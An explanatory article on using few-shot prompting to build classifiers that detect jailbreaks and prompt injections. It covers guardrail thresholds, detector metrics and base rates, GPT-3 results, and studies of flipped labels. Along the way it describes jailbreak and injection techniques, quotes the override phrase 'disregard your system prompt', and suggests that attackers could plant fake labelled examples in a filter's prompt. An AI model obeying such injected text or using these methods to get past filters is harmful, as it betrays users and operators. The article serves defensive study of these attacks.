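# Few-Shot Learning in Large Language Models and the Classification of Adversarial Inputs

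## What it means to classify an adversarial input from a few examples

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers surround such models with filters meant to stop people from getting harmful output. Many of these filters are language models too, so when a new kind of attack appears, their maintainers can give them a handful of labelled examples, perhaps five or fifty, instead of collecting thousands. Learning a task from so few examples is called few-shot learning. It became a common way to use language models after 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 performed new tasks from examples placed in its input.

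Attacks are an awkward subject for few-shot learning. A model can learn a good deal about film reviews in general from a few examples. With attacks, the examples cover only existing ones, and attackers want their next attacks to look different. The value of the examples therefore depends on how they reach the filter and how far the filter generalizes beyond them.

### From next-token probabilities to a label

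A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into the probability that each token comes next. To write a reply, it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The model computes the scores using its weights, which are numbers whose values are set by training. The input text is called the prompt, and it may contain instructions, a document, the conversation so far or labelled examples.

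A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. A language model can do this job if the prompt contains a message and asks for a one-word verdict on it. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe an open-source guardrail of this type, a guardrail being a classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges unsafe. Their system looks only at the first token of the answer, and only at the raw scores of two candidates for it. If a is the score of "unsafe" and b the score of "safe", then

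p(unsafe) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.42 and "safe" 0.18, with the remaining 0.40 spread over other words. The formula rescales the two label probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3.

The system turns that score into a decision using a threshold, the lowest score at which it blocks a message. With the same model, the system blocks a message scoring 0.7 at a threshold of 0.5 but lets it through at 0.8. Wang and Li offer presets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A lower threshold blocks more borderline attacks but also more harmless messages. Anthropic describes the same choice for the cybersecurity classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5. It widened what it calls the safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and it accepts that it will wrongly block more users.

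Many detectors are smaller models that output a score directly instead of a one-word answer, but the threshold works the same way. In both cases, a score of 0.7 should not be read as a 70% chance of an attack. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for detectors, tested one on 1,472 harmless prompts about security, and about a third scored 0.9 or higher. Raising the threshold slightly would still leave those prompts flagged as attacks.

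### Inputs from an opponent

An adversarial input is one that someone has written or altered to make a model or classifier err. A hateful post with a few letters swapped to get past a moderation filter would count. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, uses the term "adversarial example" for much the same thing.

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model give output it was safety-trained not to give. According to Kumari's *Explained* (*Business Standard*, November 2026), the usual methods are asking the model to play a character with no restrictions, hiding the request in odd spellings or a translation, and building up to the request over several innocent-looking exchanges.

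In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material that a model reads on someone else's behalf, such as a web page or an email. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a calendar event whose description an attacker wrote. When the user asks an assistant to look something up in the calendar, the assistant retrieves the attacker's instruction along with the answer. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The correct label therefore depends on where the text came from as well as what it says. "Forward the last invoice to this address" is an ordinary request when the user types it and an attack when it appears in a product review.

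*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) separates both of these from plain harmful requests, which ask for restricted content without disguise, and from extraction attacks, which try to obtain hidden system information.

Ordinary text classification assumes that future inputs will resemble the labelled ones. A company sorting support tickets into "billing" and "technical" can rely on this, since customers do not rewrite their tickets to get them misclassified. Attackers do rewrite their inputs, and they can use what they learn from each block to find the kinds of text the classifier handles worst. An average over a fixed test set therefore overstates how well the defence works. Liu treats detection rates on fixed public attacks as upper bounds for this reason, and Fomin points to earlier work in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. Vassilev and colleagues add that an evaluation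 describes a model's weaknesses at one moment, and that detectors can themselves be attacked.

Attackers can also try again. If a filter misses 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

A stricter filter would miss fewer attacks, but it would also flag more harmless inputs that resemble them. For example, one of Shire and Kim's simpler detectors gave an attack score of 0.717 to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky.

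### Three routes from examples to a classifier

The most direct method is to paste the examples into the classifier's prompt. Each example, called a demonstration, is a message with its correct label. The new message goes at the end, and the model continues the pattern by supplying the missing label. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights. Prompting is zero-shot if the prompt holds only an instruction, one-shot with one demonstration and few-shot with several. In their experiments, "several" typically meant 10 to 100, because that was how many fitted into GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. The classifier can be updated for a new attack by editing the prompt, which takes minutes. The drawback is that the demonstrations take up space in the prompt and require extra computation, potentially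 for every message the filter screens.

Fine-tuning instead changes the model's weights by training it further on labelled messages until it favours the right labels, so the prompt no longer needs demonstrations. Brown and colleagues wrote that this usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. They also warned that the risk of spurious correlations grows as models become more expressive and training data becomes narrower. Twenty examples of one jailbreak are very narrow training data. If all twenty open with the same role-play sentence and no harmless example does, a model can fit the data perfectly by relying on that sentence. The sentence is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without reflecting what makes an input harmful. Brown and colleagues expected few-shot prompting to carry less of this risk, but reported that its results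 had so far been much worse than those of the best fine-tuned models.

The remaining approach uses the examples as seeds. A language model writes many new versions of each one, and developers train the classifier on the enlarged set. When the seed is an attack observed in use, this is called proliferation. Shire and Kim did something similar for two types of attack with few labelled examples. They had GPT-4o-mini write three paraphrases of each real attack and gave each paraphrase the original's label, which avoided new labelling. However, the paraphrases were more uniform than real attacks, and all three of their detectors scored higher on generated test examples than on examples from real sources. Training on synthetic data relies on the generator varying the things an attacker will vary. If it changes only the wording, a classifier can still learn the shortcut, even with thousands of examples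 instead of twenty.

### Three distances of generalization

Asking whether the model generalizes is too vague, because new attacks can differ slightly or greatly from the examples.

A new instance of a seen attack is closest to the examples. It keeps the technique and the framing and changes only the payload, as when the same role-play preamble introduces a different forbidden question. A variant of a seen attack keeps the technique but carries it out differently. For example, someone might rewrite, translate, or encode the preamble, or move it from a chat message into a document. An unseen kind of attack uses a technique that none of the examples use, such as a request spread over ten innocuous turns when every example is a role-play prompt.

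New instances are roughly what machine-learning researchers call in-distribution inputs, drawn from the same source or kind as the examples. Unseen kinds are out-of-distribution. Variants fall somewhere in between, and people can reasonably disagree about when a heavily rewritten variant becomes an unseen kind.

An attack that looks familiar to a person can still be far from a detector's training examples. Liu searched the training data of a detector called PIGuard and found 53 of the 62 attack instructions from a public collection, all stored as short standalone prompts. Liu then placed all 62 instructions inside the outputs of simulated customer-service tools. PIGuard flagged 52.1% of the attacks whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of the others, so training on the standalone prompts gave it no advantage when the same instructions appeared in tool outputs.

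Harmless inputs also vary in how close they are to the training examples. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless, security-flavoured prompts to the training data of their best detector to try to reduce its false alarms. The share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on test prompts written in a similar style, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on security-related prompts from public collections.

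### Measuring a detector

A service might receive 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, and use a detector that flags 95% of attacks and 1% of harmless prompts.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All prompts | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 950 of 1,000, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, here 9,990 of 999,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, here 950 of 10,940, or about 8.7%, so more than nine in ten flagged prompts are harmless.

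The cause is the base rate, meaning how common attacks are in the traffic. Harmless prompts so outnumber attacks that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces far more alerts than correctly flagging 95% of the attacks. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%. On a test set where half the prompts are attacks, the same detector would have 99% precision, so a detector can do very well in a paper and still raise too many false alarms in use.

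Real detectors lose precision in the same way. The precision of Shire and Kim's best detector falls from 89.3% when one prompt in ten is an attack to 7.0% when one in a thousand is. Whether 7% is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which works through almost the same arithmetic for fraud, notes that a callback before a large transfer may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would. Similarly, false alarms are easier to justify if a guardrail sends 10,940 prompts to a second, slower check than if it refuses 9,990 innocent users.

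Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden output. This differs from the share of attacks the detector misses, because the model behind the detector may refuse anyway. *BASIS* (2026), a paper on shielding models from prompt injection, therefore computes a raw attack success rate with no defence in place as a baseline for later figures. Kumari cites Anthropic's tests on 10,000 jailbreak prompts, in which the company's classifiers reduced the rate from 86% to 4.4%.

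All of these numbers except the raw rate depend on the threshold. Two other measures average over every possible threshold. ROC AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Pure guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Because precision is in it, AUPRC moves with the base rate: guessing scores 0.5 on a half-and-half test set and 0.001 when one prompt in a thousand is an attack. ROC AUC ignores the base rate altogether. (Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold.)

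A detector can rank prompts well and still be unusable as a filter. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes ranking prompts by risk from deciding which to allow or block under a limit on false positives. Shire and Kim's best detector, whose precision drops to 7%, has a ROC AUC of 0.998. ROC AUC is more useful for comparing a detector's performance on prompts closer to and further from its training data. In Fomin's experiments, one classifier's ROC AUC was 0.996 when its test prompts came from the same datasets as its training prompts, and 0.912 when each test dataset was excluded from training.

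Liu and others instead fix the false positive rate, often at 1%, and report recall at that rate. For a 1% rate, a developer scores a large set of harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that only 1% score above it. This takes more data than "a few examples" suggests. To be reasonably confident that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 harmless prompts, none of them flagged. Harmless prompts are plentiful, so a developer can usually measure the false positive rate even when attack examples are scarce. Recall on attacks that nobody has written yet is much harder to estimate.

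## The GPT-3 few-shot result

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on ordinary language tasks, such as answering trivia questions, translating, and judging whether one sentence follows from another, but not on attacks. GPT-3 did well enough to make prompting with a few examples an attractive way to build a classifier, but it did worst on some of the tasks that most resemble classification.

### How the experiment worked

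Brown and colleagues wanted to know whether a large enough model could perform a task from a few demonstrations, without fine-tuning. They trained eight models of the same design on 300 billion tokens of text each, mostly from the web. The smallest had 125 million weights, the second largest had 13 billion, and the largest, which they called GPT-3, had 175 billion. All eight learned only to predict the next token.

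For each test question, the researchers drew examples at random from the task's training set, pasted them above the question, and took the model's answer. They ran the tests with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as were useful within the 2,048-token limit. A prompt for RTE, one of their true-or-false tasks, had the following format (the sentences here are invented):

```
The museum closes on Mondays and public holidays.
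question: The museum is open every day. True or False?
answer: False

Rosa sold her bicycle to a neighbour in May.
question: A neighbour bought Rosa's bicycle. True or False?
answer: True

The ferry arrived late because of fog.
question: Fog delayed the ferry. True or False?
answer:
```

The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible labels after the last "answer:" and took the most likely one, rather than letting the model write freely. OpenGuardrails compares "safe" with "unsafe" in much the same way. The researchers also preferred meaningful labels, such as "True" and "False", to 0 and 1. A moderation prompt can use the same layout, with posts in place of the passages and "hateful" or "acceptable" as the labels.

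The GPT-3 evaluation used more labelled data than any one prompt contained. The researchers usually drew new demonstrations for each test question, so a reported score averages over many draws, some better than others. Where a task had a separate development set (labelled examples kept aside for tuning), they tried several numbers of demonstrations on it and kept the best. Someone with only twenty examples of a new jailbreak has few to spare for tuning, and a filter with a fixed prompt uses a single draw, which may perform better or worse than the average.

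### Scores on SuperGLUE

With 32 demonstrations per task, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks. BERT-Large, an older model from Google, averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. GPT-3 needed fewer than eight demonstrations per task to outscore BERT-Large, although that comparison uses development-set scores for GPT-3 and test scores for BERT-Large.

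GPT-3 is about 500 times the size of BERT-Large, so a narrow win over it is less impressive than it sounds. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3, so their results cannot show how much of the 17-point gap to the best system comes from prompting instead of fine-tuning, and how much from other differences between the models.

| Task (accuracy, %) | What the model has to do | GPT-3, 32 demonstrations | Fine-tuned BERT-Large | Best fine-tuned system |
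|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| ReCoRD | Fill a gap in a statement about a news story | 90.2 | 71.3 | 92.5 |
| WSC | Say what a pronoun refers to | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| MultiRC | Mark each proposed answer to a question true or false | 30.5 | 24.1 | 62.3 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| RTE | Judge whether a statement follows from a passage | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
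| CB | The same, with "neither" as a third option | 75.6 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |

GPT-3 beat BERT-Large on four tasks and lost on four. Its largest wins were on COPA, ReCoRD and WSC, where the answer is a piece of text that fits the passage. Finding text that fits is close to what the model did in training. All four losses were on tasks that require the model to choose a label, such as yes or no, as a filter must. MultiRC is an exception, since it also requires labels and GPT-3 won there.

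On CB, GPT-3's accuracy was 75.6%, but its F1 was only 52.0. SuperGLUE computes F1 separately for each of CB's three labels and averages them equally, so a gap this wide suggests that GPT-3 did poorly on the rarest label. This is another warning for anyone building a filter, because "attack" is the rarest label in a filter's traffic.

### What the demonstrations added

Measuring how much the demonstrations contribute to a score requires comparing it with the score without them. Their benefit varied widely across tasks.

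| Task (accuracy, %) | No demonstrations | One | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing inserted symbols from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 |

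For the symbol task, Brown and colleagues put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of 10,000 common words and had GPT-3 recover the originals. "Succession", for example, became "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". People use a similar trick to get slurs past moderation filters, though GPT-3 only had to recover the word, not judge it. It recovered 8% of the words with no demonstrations, 45% with one and 67% with 100.

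Part of the jump from 8% to 45% may be due to a poor instruction. The instruction was to unscramble the letters, but the letters were already in the right order and the model only had to remove the symbols. A single demonstration makes the task clear. The further rise to 67% is harder to explain this way. But demonstrations did not give the model a skill it lacked. It scored below 1% on words spelled backwards, which follow an equally simple rule, even with 100 demonstrations.

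GPT-3 may have already learned many of the WebQuestions answers in training. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike its training text, and that the demonstrations let it adapt. The role of format is clearer on LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the final word of a passage. The passage alone doesn't indicate that the model should produce exactly one word and then stop. Several fill-in-the-blank examples convey this, and they raised accuracy by 10 points. One example lowered it, perhaps because the models need several to pick up the pattern.

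The benefit also grew with model size. On LAMBADA, the few-shot format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about 20 points and raised the largest model's by 10. Across 42 accuracy-based benchmarks, the average score rose steadily with size when the prompt had no demonstrations and faster when it had many. Brown and colleagues offer that average as a rough picture, not a rigorous measurement. In 2020 the model that made the best use of demonstrations was also the most expensive to run, which was inconvenient for filters, because they have to screen every message and so need to be cheap.

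### Results at or near chance

GPT-3's clearest failure is on WiC, a task in which the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In one example, "outfitter" refers to someone who equips a safari in one sentence and someone who sells boots in the other, and the official answer is that the meanings differ. GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 demonstrations, while guessing gives 50%. The researchers tried several other phrasings of the task, but none worked well.

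ANLI was almost as hard. It consists of questions, collected over three rounds, that the language models of the time answered incorrectly. The model must use a passage to classify a statement as true, false or neither, so guessing gives about 33%. Every model smaller than GPT-3 scored almost exactly that, even with demonstrations. GPT-3 got 36.8% on the first round, 34.0% on the second and 40.2% on the third. Even the third-round score was less than halfway from guessing to the best system's score.

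Both tasks require the model to compare two pieces of text. Brown and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's design partly explains the poor results. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so it processes the first text without using the second, whereas models like BERT use the words on both sides at once. A filter may have to make the same kind of comparison when deciding whether a new message uses the same trick as a demonstration. Language models have improved greatly since 2020, so these scores don't indicate what current ones can do. But they do show that a model can have a good average score while only guessing on one kind of judgement, even when given 32 correct examples.

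The "adversarial" in Adversarial Natural Language Inference (ANLI) refers to questions that were hard for earlier models, not to attacks on a filter. Nobody rewrote the questions after seeing GPT-3's answers. Any mistake on ANLI also counts against the model, whereas an attacker needs a particular one, a harmful message labelled as harmless, and the message must still work on the model behind the filter. An ANLI score measures how well a model handles difficult questions, which is only loosely related to how long it would hold out against a persistent attacker.

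Datasets of this kind also differ in difficulty. Winogrande, another test about pronouns, contains questions that were selected for difficulty too. GPT-3's accuracy on it rose from 70.2% with no demonstrations to 77.7% with many, compared with 94.0% for people.

### The argument about shortcuts

Brown and colleagues tried few-shot prompting both to save on labelled data and because they worried that fine-tuning on narrow data leads a model to rely on shortcuts. They cite earlier work in which larger models did not necessarily do better on unfamiliar inputs. They also cite evidence that a fine-tuned model's apparently human-level score on a benchmark can exaggerate how well the model does the underlying task.

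Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps what it learned from a huge variety of text, and the demonstrations only indicate which task to do. The model should therefore have less opportunity to specialize in the quirks of one dataset. With no demonstrations, the argument goes, only correlations that run through the training text as a whole can mislead it. With the twenty role-play jailbreaks, the hope would be that a prompted model classifies the messages by what their senders are trying to obtain and not by their shared opening.

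This hypothesis is reasonable, but the GPT-3 experiments do not test it. The demonstrations came from the same datasets as the test questions, so the model hardly ever had to generalize to a different kind of input. There was also no fine-tuned GPT-3 to compare it with, though other researchers have since made that comparison for other models. The argument also leaves out the risk that a system trained to continue patterns could continue the wrong one, since a prompt with twenty near-identical attacks is itself a very narrow sample.

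### Learning a task or recognizing it

Despite the name "in-context learning", Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns anything from its prompt. It might learn a new task from the demonstrations, or it might recognize a task from its training and perform it. They describe possibilities between the two, such as recognizing a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, and they expect the answer to differ between tasks.

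Translation is mostly a case of recognizing a task learned in training, because GPT-3 cannot have learned French from the 64 sentence pairs in its prompt. As examples of learning a task from the prompt, the researchers point to artificial tasks, such as using a made-up word in a sentence after being given its definition. When told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote about people who "screeghed at each other". Removing symbols from words is another candidate, since the model could rarely do it without demonstrations and web pages are unlikely to contain much practice at it. The misleading instruction weakens that evidence a little, because GPT-3 may have been able to do the task but misunderstood the request.

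If demonstrations mainly help a model recognize a task it has already learned, they should work well for types of jailbreak that were common in its training data and less well for new ones. If the model can learn a new pattern from the prompt, a few examples of a new technique could be enough. Later experiments tested which explanation holds by giving the demonstrations wrong labels and checking whether the model followed them.

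### Checking for leaked test questions

GPT-3's training text came largely from the web, and so did many of the tests. A model that has already seen a test question may remember the answer. Brown and colleagues tried to remove the overlapping passages before training, but a bug left some of them in, and training was too expensive to repeat. Instead, they measured the effect of the overlap afterwards. For most tasks, they flagged every test question that shared a run of 8 to 13 words (depending on the task) with the training text, then scored GPT-3 again on the remaining questions.

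The check flagged more than half of the questions as overlapping in a quarter of the benchmarks, but scores on the remaining questions were usually about the same. On the eight SuperGLUE tasks, they moved by roughly two points at most, and not always downwards. Many of the matches were also harmless. In three reading-comprehension datasets, every match that the researchers inspected was a source passage without the questions and answers. The symbol task had a high overlap only because the check ignored punctuation and so matched ordinary words.

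The researchers marked two results, on Winograd and PIQA, with an asterisk because they looked doubtful. The training text contained 132 of the 273 Winograd questions in a different format, and the score fell by 2.6% without the questions flagged for overlap. PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, also had flagged questions, and the score fell by three percentage points without them. The researchers suspect that the flagged PIQA questions were easier, because a model 25 times smaller, with much less room to memorize, showed a similar drop.

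The check could miss an effect of memorization if the unflagged questions happen to be easier than the rest, although Brown and colleagues think this unlikely because so many of the differences were close to zero. It also misses paraphrases, since it searches only for shared runs of words. Still, memorized test answers do not seem to explain the main result. Anyone who tests a newer model on published jailbreaks faces the same problem, since those may also be in its training data.

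### Whether demonstrations still help strong models

GPT-3 was not trained to follow instructions. Current models are trained extensively to do so, and a clear instruction may now do much of what demonstrations did in 2020. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied this for mathematics in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, using school-level word problems (GSM8K) and a harder set called MATH. Their demonstrations were solved problems with the reasoning written out, and every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step.

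Cheng and colleagues found that prompting without demonstrations scored highest on the word problems once they corrected a fault in the scoring. The instruction was to put the final answer in a box, but common scoring software looked for the last number in the reply, so it marked some correct answers wrong. Before the correction, demonstrations had raised scores by getting models to end their replies in the form the software required.

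They then tried seven ways of choosing eight demonstrations for each problem. Strong open models such as Qwen2.5-72B mostly performed the same as they did without demonstrations, or worse. Replacing half of the tokens in the demonstrations with "XXX" made little difference in most cases, which suggests that the models made little use of them. Solutions written by more capable models worked somewhat better and occasionally did slightly better than the instruction alone. But weaker and older models, including Llama 2 7B, clearly benefited from demonstrations.

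In 2020, the larger GPT-3 models gained more from demonstrations, whereas the stronger models here gained less. Both results can be true because a model has to be fairly capable to use examples, but once it can do a task from the instruction alone, examples add little. The scoring fault could also affect work on filters. If a detector answers in a full sentence and the software expects one word, demonstrations will appear to improve detection when they have only shortened the answer. Comparing the probabilities of the labels directly, as in the GPT-3 experiments, should avoid most of this.

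In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (September 2026) found large gains on a very different task. They placed fruit names on a hidden grid and showed the model a list of 48 to 80 fruits, produced by stepping at random between neighbouring squares. The model then saw a few pairs in which the second fruit lay two squares to the right of the first, and had to complete another pair. To do this properly, it had to work out the grid's layout from the list. Even the "zero-shot" version contained these example pairs, because a demonstration in this study was an entire solved puzzle with the fruits in new positions.

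The researchers tested three current closed models and limited replies to 16 tokens. They turned reasoning off for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus and set it to low for Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash. All three models improved substantially as the number of solved puzzles rose to 32, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy. Picking a fruit at random from a 16-square grid would be correct about 6% of the time.

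Much of the gain came from a shortcut. On the 16-square grids, the example pairs and the question together used 13 of the fruits, and the correct answer was always one of the other three. A model can learn this from solved puzzles and guess correctly a third of the time without knowing anything about the grid. Matsutani and colleagues found that models chose from those three fruits more often when given more demonstrations. This counts against the hope that prompting avoids shortcuts, because the demonstrations supplied one without any change to the weights.

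The shortcut does not explain all of the results. Of the answers that named one of the three remaining fruits, more than a third were correct, and in the closed models that share rose substantially with more demonstrations. The researchers also shuffled the list of fruits, which removed the layout information but still allowed elimination. Small open models did nearly as well as before, but the closed models did clearly worse, so they must have been using the layout.

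Matsutani and colleagues could also examine the internal activity of the open models, and they could read the layout of the grid from it about equally well with and without demonstrations. Erasing that information generally did more damage, relative to erasing something unrelated, when the prompt contained 16 solved puzzles than when it contained none. The demonstrations apparently helped the models use a map they had already built, which is different from both learning from scratch and simply recognizing a familiar task.

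The two studies differ in their tasks, their models and the amount of reasoning they allowed, so comparing them cannot show which difference made demonstrations useful in one and redundant in the other. Neither study involved classifying messages. A guardrail that answers in a single token has no room to reason, as in the fruit puzzles. But it may already be able to recognize the target category, just as the strong models in the mathematics study could already solve the problems. If so, demonstrations should help little with a plainly worded threat and more with an attack whose pattern is new to the model.

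## What labelled examples in a prompt do

Researchers tested whether a model needs correct labels on the examples in its prompt by keeping the messages and changing only the labels. If the model answers just as well with wrong labels, a maintainer who adds a new jailbreak marked "unsafe" is giving it much less information than it seems.

### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gave six language models 16 labelled examples per prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones. The models ranged from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, and the 26 datasets included hate speech detection. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 points on average in classification.

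Other changes lowered scores more. When the researchers replaced the demonstration texts with random sentences from elsewhere, scores mostly fell by 3 to 16 points. When they used random English words as labels, models that had to produce the label lost 5 to 16 points. They concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model what the inputs look like, which answers are available and how to lay out the reply.

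In a task with two labels, about half of randomly assigned labels are right by chance, so the prompt contains mixed evidence rather than consistent evidence for a different rule. Min and colleagues also tested prompts in which every label was wrong. Some models still kept nearly all the benefit of having demonstrations, but GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points in classification.

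### Flipped labels

Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, made the labels consistently wrong. In the sentiment task, for example, they swapped the positive and negative labels on every review. They used 16 demonstrations per class but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the demonstrations keeps its normal score, a model that guesses gets 50%, and a model that follows the flipped labels scores well below 50%.

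When the example labels in the prompt were flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, averaged over six tasks that included hate speech detection. Reversing every answer would have brought it to about 10%, so the model followed the flipped labels most of the time. Small models hardly changed their answers. Even the largest GPT-3 model dropped only to about chance, so the flipped labels disrupted its answers without reversing them.

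The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so the models could not rely on the labels' meanings. Large models did nearly as well as before, while the performance of small models dropped much more. On the hate speech dataset ETHOS, two of OpenAI's weaker Codex models scored around chance and the strongest scored over 80%.

Most guardrails use models trained to follow instructions. Google's Flan-PaLM models, which are PaLM models further trained on tasks phrased as instructions, learned "foo" and "bar" labels better than the original models did. But with flipped labels, their accuracy never fell below chance, while PaLM's fell as low as 31%. The extra training apparently made the models rely more on what the label words mean. It does not always prevent flipping, since text-davinci-002 also belongs to an instruction-trained family.

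### Changes in confidence

Accuracy can hide a large change in a model's confidence. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.95 to 0.6, the model still gives the right answer. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) therefore also measures log likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The paper tests open models from the LLaMA and Falcon families with every number of demonstrations that fits in the prompt.

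Random labels nearly always lowered log likelihood on tasks that the model could do at all. For LLaMA-2 70B on hate speech, it fell by 0.34, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct label fell by about 29%. Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons why the 2022 study found so little effect. It did not measure probabilities, it used only 16 demonstrations although the damage grows as demonstrations are added, and only one of its models had over 20 billion weights. Some of its tasks were also so hard for the models that their scores may have had little room to fall.

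To rule out that the models were just recognizing a familiar task, the researchers also built a dataset from private messages between two members of the team, which no model could have seen in training. They asked the models who had written each message. All but one model beat guessing, and accuracy rose with more demonstrations, so the models must have learned something from the labels.

With flipped labels, models gave the flipped answer more often than chance, but their confidence levelled off below what they reached with ordinary labels. More demonstrations would probably not have closed the gap. Models learned arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" more easily than flipped ones. This suggests that an operator whose definition of "unsafe" differs from the usual one might do better with a neutral label name, although nobody in these studies tried that on a filter.

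Models also gave more weight to recent demonstrations. Kossen and colleagues switched from ordinary to flipped labels halfway through a prompt, or the other way round. By the end of the prompt, the models had seen equal numbers of both, but they leaned towards the labelling they had seen last. A filter's prompt ends with the message under review, so an attacker could put fake labelled examples there, which would sit closer to the answer than the maintainer's real ones.

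### Small models

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) argued that models with 1 to 12 billion weights cannot flip their labels. The paper covers eight open models and eight tasks, with one to eight demonstrations. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can do that, so it would be zero for any model.

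The accuracy figures are more informative. The table shows some of them for eight demonstrations, measured against the true labels. SST-2 consists of film reviews.

| Model (accuracy, %) | SST-2, correct labels | SST-2, flipped | ETHOS, correct labels | ETHOS, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9 | 37.4 | 75.2 | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 92.5 | 47.4 | 66.8 | 53.7 |
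| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0 | 52.1 | 78.1 | 36.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-trained | 90.7 | 81.6 | 69.1 | 57.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-trained | 93.1 | 63.0 | 75.1 | 43.1 |

The base Llama model gave the flipped answer to most film reviews, so some small models can partly follow flipped labels. Its score was still 83.4% with two flipped demonstrations and 66.4% with four, so it might have fallen further with more than eight. The instruction-trained Llama followed the flipped labels less, as Flan-PaLM did. The low ETHOS scores are weaker evidence that models follow flipped labels, because the base Llama and Qwen2.5 scored only about 40% on ETHOS without any demonstrations. Even so, flipping the labels lowered each model's score by about 40 points.

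### A mechanism for labelling

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three small models use labelled examples internally. The models were Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, all base models without instruction training. A typical prompt had twelve lines like the first two here, followed by an unlabelled one (the sentences are invented):

```
The train left an hour late -> bar
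We had a lovely walk by the lake -> foo
The hotel lost our booking ->
```

The correct answer is "bar", because that label follows the complaints in the examples. The model cannot have learned this pairing in training, so it has to get it from the prompt.

A language model processes text in layers, and at every token it maintains a long list of numbers that each layer updates. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. A head compares what it is looking for with a key at each earlier token, then copies over a value, mostly from the tokens whose keys match best. In Qwen3-4B, the labelling works as follows:

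1. In the middle layers, about twenty heads copy the class of each sentence to the label that follows it. Each label token then holds the class of the sentence as its key and the label itself as its value. In the first line above, the key is "complaint" and the value is "bar".
2. At the final arrow, the model computes the class of the new sentence, here also "complaint".
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare this class with the stored keys and copy the labels whose keys match.
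4. The last layers turn the copied labels into a higher probability for "bar".

The way a model uses labelled examples in a prompt is closer to looking something up than to fitting a rule. Gao and Gao found no step that resembled the gradual adjustment of weights in training.

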